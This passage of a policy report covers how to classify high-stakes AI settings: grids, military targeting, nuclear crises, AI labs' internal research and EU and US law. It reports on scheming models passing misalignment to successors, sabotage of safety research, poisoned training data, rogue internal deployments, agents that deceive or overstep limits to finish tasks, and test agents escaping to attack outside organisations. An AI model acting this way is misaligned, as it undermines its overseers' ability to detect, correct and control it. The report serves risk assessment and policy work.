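| Forecasting tomorrow's demand | Yes, if too few power plants are ready | Only if reserves are thin, because operators have hours |
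| Adjusting power plants minute by minute | Yes | Probably, unless independent limits exist |

Billing, a back-office use, meets neither criterion, while minute-by-minute control meets both. The two uses in between could contribute to a severe failure but usually leave people time to prevent it.

Some uses of forecasting can belong higher in the table than others. According to *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, operators use forecasts made hours to days ahead to schedule reserves, and forecasts made minutes to hours ahead to balance supply and demand in real time. An error in the shorter-term forecast leaves much less time to respond, and almost none if software acts on the forecast automatically.

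A grid controller may also be least reliable when a malfunction would do the most harm. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, point out that AI systems designed for statistically predictable uncertainty struggle with cascading failures, which go beyond the assumptions of their training. They recommend limiting the systems' autonomy. An assessor who treated the chance of a malfunction and the chance that it escalates as independent could badly underestimate the risk. Suppose a grid is under severe strain 1% of the time. During strain, the controller malfunctions once in 1,000 tasks and half of its malfunctions escalate. At other times, it malfunctions once in 100,000 tasks and 1% escalate. Averaging each rate over the year and multiplying the averages gives about three severe events in 10 million tasks. The correct figure, found by multiplying the rates within each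 condition before averaging, is about 51.

AI can also prevent failures. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* describes control rooms where people monitor thousands of data points, and proposes using AI to check transformers for degraded oil, worn insulation and overheating. Experts suspect such faults contributed to the fire that closed Heathrow Airport in 2025. This is a good reason to use AI on the grid, but a monitoring system does not need control of the power plants, so an operator can get much of the benefit without creating the most dangerous setting in the table.

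### Advice, targeting and command

Military uses of AI range from scanning archive documents to selecting live targets. Much of the range between them is *decision support*, in which an AI system gathers or analyses information for a person who decides. In October 2026 the Pentagon launched a pilot in which AI helps to manage classified information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). An AI system that warns of incoming missiles also provides decision support, but an officer may have only minutes to judge whether the warning is real. Because the term indicates very little about the stakes, an assessor needs to know what decision the system supports and how long people have to question its advice.

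In *targeting*, a system proposes or selects what to attack. A mistake can kill people within minutes and can't be reversed, so the possible harm is severe. Whether the harm escalates depends largely on scale. A commander may be able to stop after one mistaken strike, but a system that proposes 500 targets a day with a 2% error rate produces ten wrong ones daily. Human reviewers can reject those only as far as their time and information allow.

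In *command*, a system coordinates several units or chooses how to respond to an opponent. One error can then misdirect a whole force, and the opponent's reaction can add to the harm. In the RAND story about jamming drones, for example, the jamming starts a regional conflict, although an assessor who scored each action by its direct harm would rank it well below a lethal strike.

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, raised the possibility of a "flash war" in an interview with 80,000 Hours, in which the two sides could interact so fast that people struggle to control the escalation. Knight Capital's runaway trading is a partial precedent, but Knight could eventually end the episode by disconnecting its own system. A military that switched off its AI system would still face the opponent's forces, so a working off switch reduces persistence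 less in military command than in almost any other setting.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) provides some experimental evidence on how language models behave in command. Three models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, played opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises. Each model took part in 14 of the 21 games. Nine games were open-ended and ran for up to 40 turns. The other 12, set in scenarios such as a standoff or a threat to the regime's survival, had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns that the models knew about.

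The models did not treat nuclear weapons as off limits. Full strategic attacks were rare, but no model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under great pressure.

These results are weak evidence about how often a model would escalate a real crisis. The 21 games covered six scenarios, an average of only 3.5 games each. Every game began with one side as the aggressor, so the games don't measure how often a model would start a crisis in peacetime. Comparing models is even harder, because Gemini played ten of its 14 games under a deadline and Claude only six. A model may also behave differently if it suspects that nobody can get hurt, and newer models have replaced all three. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers a wider range of choices, including proliferation and arms control.

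The games undermine the assumption that a model trained on human writing will share the human reluctance to use nuclear weapons. That matters more for classification than the exact rate. A planner who wants to rely on a model's restraint should have to demonstrate that the model has it.

### US rules on autonomous weapons

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them, with exceptions for some defensive systems.

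In June 2026, President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). In a September speech, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

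Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, observed in July that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and argued for an update. The definition determines which weapons need senior approval, so a small revision could remove a weapon from review without making it any safer. With a new command on the way, an assessor should check the wording in force at each review.

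A military setting can comply with the directive and still be high-stakes. "Appropriate" judgment can mean approving each target or deciding once where and for how long a weapon may operate. Deciding once leaves much less opportunity to stop a malfunction. Assessors also can't rely on the EU's AI Act to classify military systems, because the Act excludes them.

### Uses to refuse outright

For most settings, Stix and colleagues recommend using a checklist to decide whether the remaining risks outweigh the benefits and, if so, whether to reject the deployment. But they say people should reject a few uses whatever the benefits and safeguards. These are uses where a loss of control would have "critical and absolute consequences", such as direct control of nuclear weapons.

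Refusing to weigh benefits at all makes sense when nobody can estimate the risk. Suppose a nuclear war would cost $100 trillion and automated control would save $1 billion a year. If the system had a one-in-a-million chance of starting a war each year, the expected harm would be $100 million a year and automation would look worthwhile. But no available test could distinguish that risk from a one-in-10,000 chance, at which the expected harm would be $10 billion a year and automation would look reckless.

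The best argument for automation is that people make mistakes too. Officers get tired and frightened, and they misread screens. In 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on US warning displays as a Soviet attack. An automated system might have noticed the mismatch with other sensors sooner. In 1983, however, a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be a false alarm. An automated system with the authority to retaliate might have acted on it.

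Two incidents are too few to show whether people or machines are more reliable, and the longer record does not help much. If mistaken launches happened once in 27 years on average, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 80 years. Human control could therefore be more dangerous than its record suggests, which is a point in favour of automation. But supporters of automation have to show that a machine would do better. To be 95% confident that a system would launch by mistake less than once in 10,000 years on average, they would need about 30,000 years of operation without a failure, or simulations whose realism nobody could verify. Engineers can compare the record of AI that monitors transformers with that of human operators, because transformers fail often enough.

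AI systems could also provide much of the possible benefit without being given control. For example, a system could compare a missile warning with data from other sensors and advise commanders to wait, without being able to launch anything. Commanders might still trust it too much, so nuclear warning would remain a high-stakes setting even if direct AI control were banned.

A ban is easiest to justify when the harm would be enormous and irreversible, and when no one could gather enough evidence to show that the system was safe. Automated control of water pumps may be dangerous, but it doesn't qualify because engineers can test it and install physical limits. Extending the ban to every high-stakes setting would rule out useful systems and make the ban harder to defend where it matters most.

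### Using a model's mistakes to set its permissions

For military uses that go ahead, Pistillo and colleagues propose deciding what the AI system may do by starting from its errors on tests designed for the mission. The organisation first gives the system questions that resemble its intended work. It then identifies the wrong answers that occur too often to be chance, and lists the affordances and permissions the system would need to act on each one. Finally, it removes any that a wrong answer requires but the correct answer does not. This applies *least privilege*, the security principle that a system should have only the access its task requires.

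Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises notes from a top-secret briefing for an analyst with a lower clearance. When some lines are unmarked, the correct response is to suggest markings for them, leave them out of the summary, and refer them to a human reviewer. The three wrong responses are to mark them all top secret, mark them all unclassified, or include them in the summary unmarked. Pistillo and colleagues would remove two of the ten listed permissions, editing the notes to add markings and writing summaries that draw on unmarked lines, neither of which the correct response requires.

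The example is persuasive because the wrong responses overstep in ways that the correct one does not. The method would help much less with errors of judgement. A targeting assistant that recommends the wrong building uses the same permissions as one that recommends the right one, so there is no extra permission to remove. An organisation would have to slow the decision down, add an independent check or not use the assistant for targeting.

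The method also finds only the errors that its questions provoke. The assistant in the example keeps permission to read top-secret files and send summaries to the analyst, so it could still include a correctly marked top-secret line by mistake. A more capable model might answer every question correctly, leaving the organisation no errors to work from, and still fail in real use. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that tests can be unrealistic or incomplete and that models may recognise them, and they present the method as a complement to fuller threat modelling. They illustrate it with a single invented question rather than a trial on a working system. The Pentagon's classification pilot would be a natural place for such a trial.

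## AI companies' own research as a high-stakes setting

AI companies that use their own models for research have them write code, produce training data and run tests. Although the models don't control a power station or a weapon, Stix and colleagues rank this work with infrastructure and the military because much of it goes into building the next model. An unnoticed fault in one model can change how its successor behaves, and that successor may then be used in hospitals, utilities and armed forces.

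Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the catastrophic risks from the company's own models, describes the company's wide use of Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. Its work included research, model training, security and the safeguards on released models, sometimes with a human operator and sometimes without one.

Only some work at an AI company is high-stakes. A model that drafts job adverts can do little harm, while one that grades its successor's safety tests could do a lot. Anthropic said it would consider serious harm very unlikely if models could not reliably complete complex technical tasks and people were heavily involved in reviewing their work. It would consider such harm highly plausible if models routinely did important technical work with very little oversight, as senior staff do. It expected companies to use models this way once the models were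 as capable as its own research scientists. A research team can therefore become a high-stakes setting just by delegating more work to models.

### How a fault could reach the next model

Apollo Research analyzes this threat in terms of an AI system that meets three conditions: it works on AI research, it can automate at least part of that research, and it tends to *scheme*, meaning it takes hidden actions in pursuit of goals its developer does not share. Such a system could pass its misalignment on to its successors. Because it hides its intentions, a developer could use it without knowing that it schemes.

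The third condition is stricter than it needs to be, because a model can also pass on an ordinary flaw. Suppose a company has a model grade its successor's practice answers, and a grading error gives full marks to any answer that includes a statement that it was checked. The successor learns to report checks it never made. The company then uses that successor to test the next model.

Each new model gives the company another chance to find the fault, but these chances may not be independent. Suppose the company's checks catch the fault 70% of the time. If three rounds of checks were independent, the fault would get through all of them 2.7% of the time. But if the faulty models help write the later tests, a fault that got through once will probably get through again. If the second and third rounds each miss it 90% of the time, it gets through all three about 24% of the time.

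Knight Capital's staff saw that something was wrong as soon as the market opened, but this failure would be harder to notice because nothing would stop working. The grading flaw might enter in January, the company might release the successor in June, and the first serious harm might come the following spring. Comparing the time to harm with the response time still works, because people can respond months too late as well as minutes too late. However, the slow pace fits poorly with the "rapid" cascade in Stix and colleagues' second mark of a high-stakes setting.

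Reversing the harm could also be difficult. The company could return to an older model, but it would need to identify the last sound one. By then, code and data from the faulty model might be in several others, and customers might depend on those models. If a copy of the faulty model had left the company's control, the company could not retrain it.

The harm is also indirect. In February, Anthropic gave priority to faults that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion and has a 2% chance of happening, its expected harm is $2 trillion. A fault that raises the chance to 3% adds $1 trillion of expected harm, even though it has not yet injured anyone or cost anyone money. An assessor who counted only direct damage would miss nearly all of this harm.

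### Anthropic's breakdown of the risk

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses the term "misalignment in high-stakes settings" for a threat in which a model with powerful affordances inside an organisation uses them, without human direction, to exploit, manipulate or tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions. This raises the risk of significant harm later, for example by altering the results of AI safety research.

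The definition covers any organisation, but seven of the eight routes to harm that Anthropic lists start inside an AI developer. They include holding back effort on safety research, hiding weaknesses in code and corrupting the training data of future models. The eighth is undermining decisions in a major government.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the August definition of misalignment, which applies to a single computation rather than to a whole model. A computation is misaligned, whether or not anyone can observe it, if it could plausibly influence the model's output and if a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for the model. A model can therefore be misaligned in some tasks and not in others.

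According to Mowshowitz, the August threat model excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. In February, Anthropic had included "innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". The narrower version is easier to analyse, but the flawed grader in the example above would do the same damage whether it had a hidden aim or a bug. The August rating therefore does not cover everything that could go wrong in the setting.

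Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds. *Known* misalignment is the kind it has reason to think exists. *Pervasive* misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it. *Context-dependent* misalignment appears only under conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. For each kind, the calculation is:

*risk = chance that the misalignment is present × harm expected if it is × share of that harm that people fail to prevent*

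Anthropic then adds the three results. It gives verbal ratings instead of numbers:

| Kind of misalignment | Presence and expected harm | Would people prevent catastrophic harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Present, but expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to be present | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

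The formula is true by definition, as Mowshowitz points out, so any disagreement has to be about the ratings. Mowshowitz rejects the "somewhat likely" in the second row because, if pervasive misalignment exists, the company has already failed to notice it, so there is little reason to expect the company to prevent the harm. Suppose such misalignment has a 1% chance of existing and would cause $1 trillion of harm. The risk would be $2 billion if people failed to prevent a fifth of that harm, but $8 billion if whatever hid the misalignment also made them fail to prevent four-fifths. The objection is good because the third factor should assume that the misalignment exists and that everyone has missed it.

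Many of the ratings also depend on Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine human oversight. Anthropic acknowledges that if this claim is false, many of the other claims fail too.

#### Why external use gets a lower rating

Anthropic considers catastrophic harm less likely from its customers' use of its models than from its own use, because it expects external use to be lower in volume and more conservative. The August edition focuses on two models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2, which only Anthropic's staff could use.

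External use gets the lower risk rating even though Anthropic thinks people are only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it, compared with "likely" for internal use, at least when the misalignment is known or context-dependent. The ratings differ because of what people do with the models, which is a reason to classify by setting.

However, this comparison averages over many customers, and a rival company that used Claude to train its own models would be in much the same setting as Anthropic. In February, Anthropic expected other leading AI developers to use Opus 4.6, but it knew less about how outsiders used the model than about its own use.

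#### From "very low" to "low"

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic gave almost the same rating in February 2026. The August edition raised it to "low" for the period up to 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates that edition to 14 August.

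According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents and greater uncertainty as reasons for the higher rating. It still thought its arguments probably supported "very low", so the change reflects less trust in those arguments rather than a higher estimate of any one factor. The overall rating also had to be at least "low" because Anthropic separately rated one part of the total, the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low". Mowshowitz considers "very low" misleading and leans towards "medium".

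The ratings "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, so nobody can settle which is right. Annual chances of one in a thousand and one in a million could both be called "low", though they differ a thousandfold in expected harm. To use such a rating, a policymaker would first have to ask for a range of probabilities.

### METR's reviews of the evidence

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the report's August edition. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

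Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind the rating would detect a higher risk.

A low risk rating that depends on a model's limited capabilities can become outdated with the next model. Doubt about the methods is just as serious. Suppose a method gives a rating of "low" 90% of the time when the risk is low, but also 70% of the time when it is high. Someone who began with even odds should be only about 56% confident that the risk is low after seeing that rating. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but this does not show that Anthropic had proved it.

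METR had reached a similar verdict on a separate part of the February edition, about AI that automates research. In its review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but partly because of evidence that had appeared since. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before fully automating it.

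In the August edition, Anthropic said its models had not reached its early-warning threshold, the point at which AI makes AI progress twice as fast as it was before AI contributed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The risk could be low even if they had, because Anthropic treats the threshold as a warning of danger to come.

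### Internal agents at four companies

Other companies besides Anthropic use their models this way. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents that runs autonomously without anyone's knowledge or permission. For the report, the four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used those models.

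METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have made it highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a later summary, explains that the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

When progress was easy to verify, the agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had taken an egregious action to gain long-term power.

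The companies could leave the study at any point without METR disclosing it, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its assessment. Both practices probably made the published account milder, which makes the worrying finding more credible and the reassuring one slightly less credible. METR also expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so its findings from March are a poor guide to conditions at the end of the year.

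The reassurance also covers less than it may seem to. A model can pass a fault to its successor while doing only its assigned work, in which case there are no rogue agents to find or shut down.

### Whether AI research speeds itself up

Apollo argues that AI research is a high-stakes setting partly because it could keep accelerating. Better models speed up research, which produces even better models sooner, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle would leave less time to find a fault inherited from earlier models, and would produce a more powerful model with that fault. According to Mowshowitz, the most extreme version of this loop that Anthropic considers would have the same effect as scaling up AI development between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year.

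People who expect slower, more ordinary progress can accept that AI saves researchers time and still doubt that the gains compound. Some research steps are hard to speed up, such as waiting for a large experiment to run on a limited number of chips. If AI makes 60% of the work ten times faster and leaves the other 40% unchanged, research becomes only about 2.2 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, research would be only 2.5 times faster. New discoveries may also become harder to find, which would offset some of the gain.

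The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI companies' research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

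The threshold counts only the acceleration that comes from AI. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, its contribution alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before, which is less than double. The same calculation at the ends of the interval gives 1.4 and 2.4. Anthropic's models may therefore have crossed the threshold by October, but the estimate does not show that they had. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the models appear to have crossed it ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, the loop described above).

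There is also reason for caution, because when METR included models from all developers, progress was only 1.4 times as fast as before. METR said that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the choice of analysis. On the other hand, Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Results above such forecasts are some evidence against expecting slower progress.

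The sceptics' calculations also allow for a doubling, so the main disagreement is over whether the pace will keep rising. METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent this, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. It also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so sceptics have little reason to defer to METR's judgement.

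Several observations would help to decide between the two views:

| What to watch | Favours self-reinforcing acceleration | Favours slower progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pace at Anthropic | Keeps rising, even after allowing for extra chips and staff | Levels off at around twice the old rate |
| Pace at other developers | Rises towards Anthropic's | Stays near its present level, or Anthropic's falls towards it |
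| Bottlenecks | AI finds ways to learn as much from fewer experiments | Researchers spend more and more of their time waiting for chips |
| Tests of research skill | Higher scores lead to faster progress | Scores rise, but progress does not speed up |

Anthropic's CoBench test could help with the last row. It measures how often a model can find the root cause of research problems that staff have already solved. According to Mowshowitz, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%, while Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%. If a later model reached 85% and the pace of research hardly changed, that would be strong evidence for the sceptics.

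AI capabilities are becoming harder to measure. According to a news report on the trading platform Webull, Anthropic is less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests have begun to *saturate*, meaning they no longer register improvements. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported the same difficulty with public models. Measuring the risk itself is harder still. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that researchers have no agreed way to test whether more capable AI systems would try to weaken human control or take control themselves, and calls for outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible.

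Policymakers can classify AI research before this dispute is settled. If the sceptics are right, companies will have more time between models to find a fault, which lowers the escalation probability. But even when progress is slow, a model can pass a fault on to its successor, and a flawed safety test can let a dangerous successor through.

Researchers could study inheritance separately from acceleration. They could plant a harmless flaw in a model, let that model help train and test a successor, and have colleagues who don't know about the flaw look for it. If such flaws usually survived several generations unnoticed, even a slow-moving AI company would need strict safeguards on the work that shapes its next model. If the flaws usually faded, or the colleagues caught them early, the case for classifying AI companies' own research as high-stakes would depend much more on acceleration.

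## What existing laws classify and what they leave out

Several governments have already sorted AI systems into legal classes, and reusing one would save policymakers a lot of work. A legal class is useful for addressing loss of control only if it identifies settings where a malfunction could do severe harm and spread before people could stop it. Lawmakers mostly designed their classes for other problems, such as software that unfairly refuses someone a job.

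### How a use becomes high-risk in Europe

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed classification. Under Article 6, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that certain EU safety laws cover and an independent body must check before sale. Lifts are one such product. A system is also high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

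Most of the listed uses involve judging a person, for example to admit a student, grant a benefit or approve a loan. For critical infrastructure, the list instead covers safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

In July 2026 the EU narrowed the term "safety component". According to the preamble of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a safety function must be part of the provider's intended purpose, and software meant only for convenience, efficiency or better performance has no safety function. But under the amended Article 6, reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, a system still counts as a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

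That addition is the closest Article 6 comes to the first mark of a high-stakes setting, because it depends on what a malfunction would do. The provider of the water company's assistant could describe it as a customer-service tool. But once the assistant can lower the pressure across a city, a malfunction could contaminate the water, so the assistant would probably count as a safety component. The addition does not cover a failure that causes large financial losses without endangering anyone's health, and it applies regardless of how fast a failure spreads.

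Providers do not have to comply with the high-risk rules yet. The rules for Annex III uses were due to apply from August 2026, but the July amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 and the rules for regulated products to 2 August 2028 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 6*). The EU's reasons included late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The European Commission also had to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but in September it was still referring providers to a draft.

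### Providers who classify themselves

A provider can conclude that its system is not high-risk even though the use is on the list. Under Article 6(3), it is enough that the provider intends the system to do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
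- prepare for an assessment that one of the listed uses involves

A system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates them using personal data, is always high-risk. A tool that scores job candidates therefore could not qualify for the exemption, although one that converts their CVs to a standard format could.

These conditions make sense for decisions about people, since reformatting a CV has little influence on who gets the job. They work much less well for loss of control, because they concern the system's task and not its access. Suppose an ambulance service uses an agent to label finished emergency calls by type. Labelling is a narrow procedural task, so the provider could take the agent out of the high-risk class. If the agent's login also let it edit the live queue, it could delete unanswered calls, much as the coding agent wiped a production database.

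The provider makes this judgement itself. Before the system goes on sale, it has to write down its reasoning and enter the system in a register. It must show the reasoning to national authorities if they ask, but it does not need their approval. The provider knows the system best but also has the most to gain from the lighter class, and a wrong assessment may never be examined. Authorities can use the register to find these systems, but a provider who decides that a use is not in Annex III at all does not have to register anything.

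The Commission can add uses to Annex III, and the criteria it must consider under Article 7 are much closer to those an assessor would use. They include how autonomously a system acts, whether a person can override it, how many people it could harm, and how easily someone could reverse the result. But providers do not have to apply these criteria to their own systems, and the criteria leave out how much time people have to intervene and what else would fail. The Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas. AI research is not one of them, so the Commission could not add it under this power.

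### Duties that follow the model

Annex III lists high-risk uses, but a model that can write a poem, a contract or a computer virus has no single use. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, says in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act* (Tech Policy Press) that it and others warned of this gap in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. In November 2021, Slovenia, which then chaired the EU's Council of national ministers, suggested treating general-purpose AI separately.

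The Act now gives providers of general-purpose models duties that apply however customers use the models. All providers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. According to Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk, evaluate the models, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can designate others.

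The Code of Practice, which providers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, lists loss of control as a systemic risk. Annex III does not mention it. The Code also covers both features that Annex III lacks. When providers look for further systemic risks, they must consider whether a risk could materialise faster than people could respond and whether it could set off a chain of other harms. The Code's list of risk sources includes a model's access to tools and infrastructure, and the level of human oversight.

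This is most of what an assessor needs, but it applies to the model's risks as a whole. A utility that connects the model to its pumps cannot look up its setting in the Code, and the model's provider may not know about the connection.

The Act's definition of a serious incident is also an awkward fit. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), it includes deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, violations of fundamental-rights law, and a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Read literally, the last item would exclude a continent-wide blackout if engineers restored power two days later, so the blackout would count only if it also caused one of the other harms. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

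### Whether the research exemption covers testing

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes military systems and contains two exemptions for research. Article 2(6), as worded in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* notes that this second exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions.

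In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had attacked three organisations during tests. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies, and that the cases raised doubts about whether the Act's wording covers models that escape from a test.

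Some lawyers think the research exemption puts testing beyond the Act's reach, Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. In Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, describes the Act as "product legislation", built around the moments when a company puts something on the market or into service. He sees no clear consensus on how regulators' powers apply to a model before either happens.

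The Commission takes the opposite view. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. This is hard to reconcile with a broad research exemption, since most of that period can pass before release. But a duty to assess risk would be of little use if it began only after the riskiest tests were over.

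A company's everyday use of its own models raises a similar problem. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, examines arguments on both sides and calls it an open question whether the Act applies. The words "sole purpose" favour applying it, because a company that uses an agent to build models for sale also has a commercial purpose. The Act also counts a provider's own use of a system within the EU as putting it into service, which would end the exemption for testing before that point, though this argument is weaker when the company runs the agent in California.

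Recital 97 of the Act excludes a model that a provider uses only for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. An agent that writes much of the code for the next commercial model could well count as essential. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act because it stays in-house.

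The exception for real-world testing probably does not cover an agent that escapes by accident. Under the Act, such testing is a planned, temporary procedure with human participants and official approval. An accidental escape is not a planned test, even though the agent reaches the real world.

As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission had sent both companies requests for information and was still assessing their replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations in December or January, and said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Fines could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

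Even if the Commission wins, restricting a model's sale in the EU or having the provider withdraw it does little about a model the provider never sold. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut one model down and moved to another. He suggests that regulators clarify what else they could require, such as restricting internet access until the provider has fixed the problem. This removes an affordance, so it would work as well before a model's release as after.

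### American rules for agencies and developers

The US federal definition of *high-impact AI* comes from memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. An agency's AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that have a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum lists uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact, including safety-critical functions of infrastructure such as dams and electrical grids. If one of an agency's uses is on the list, the agency can still decide that it does not meet the definition, but has to document why.

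This usefully goes beyond Annex III by including effects on strategic assets and classified information, but it still concerns what an agency does with the system's output. A federal agency with a call-labelling agent like the ambulance service's would look at the effect of the labels and could easily overlook the agent's access to delete calls. The memorandum also does not apply to private companies or national security systems.

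California's SB 53 classifies developers rather than settings. It applies to those that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and it puts heavier duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk from using their models internally, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of that internal risk.

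All developers the law covers must report "critical safety incidents", which fall into four categories. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that three of the four require actual harm, and that laws in New York and Illinois use an identical definition. Loss of control is one of those three, so a developer does not have to report it under that heading unless it kills or injures someone.

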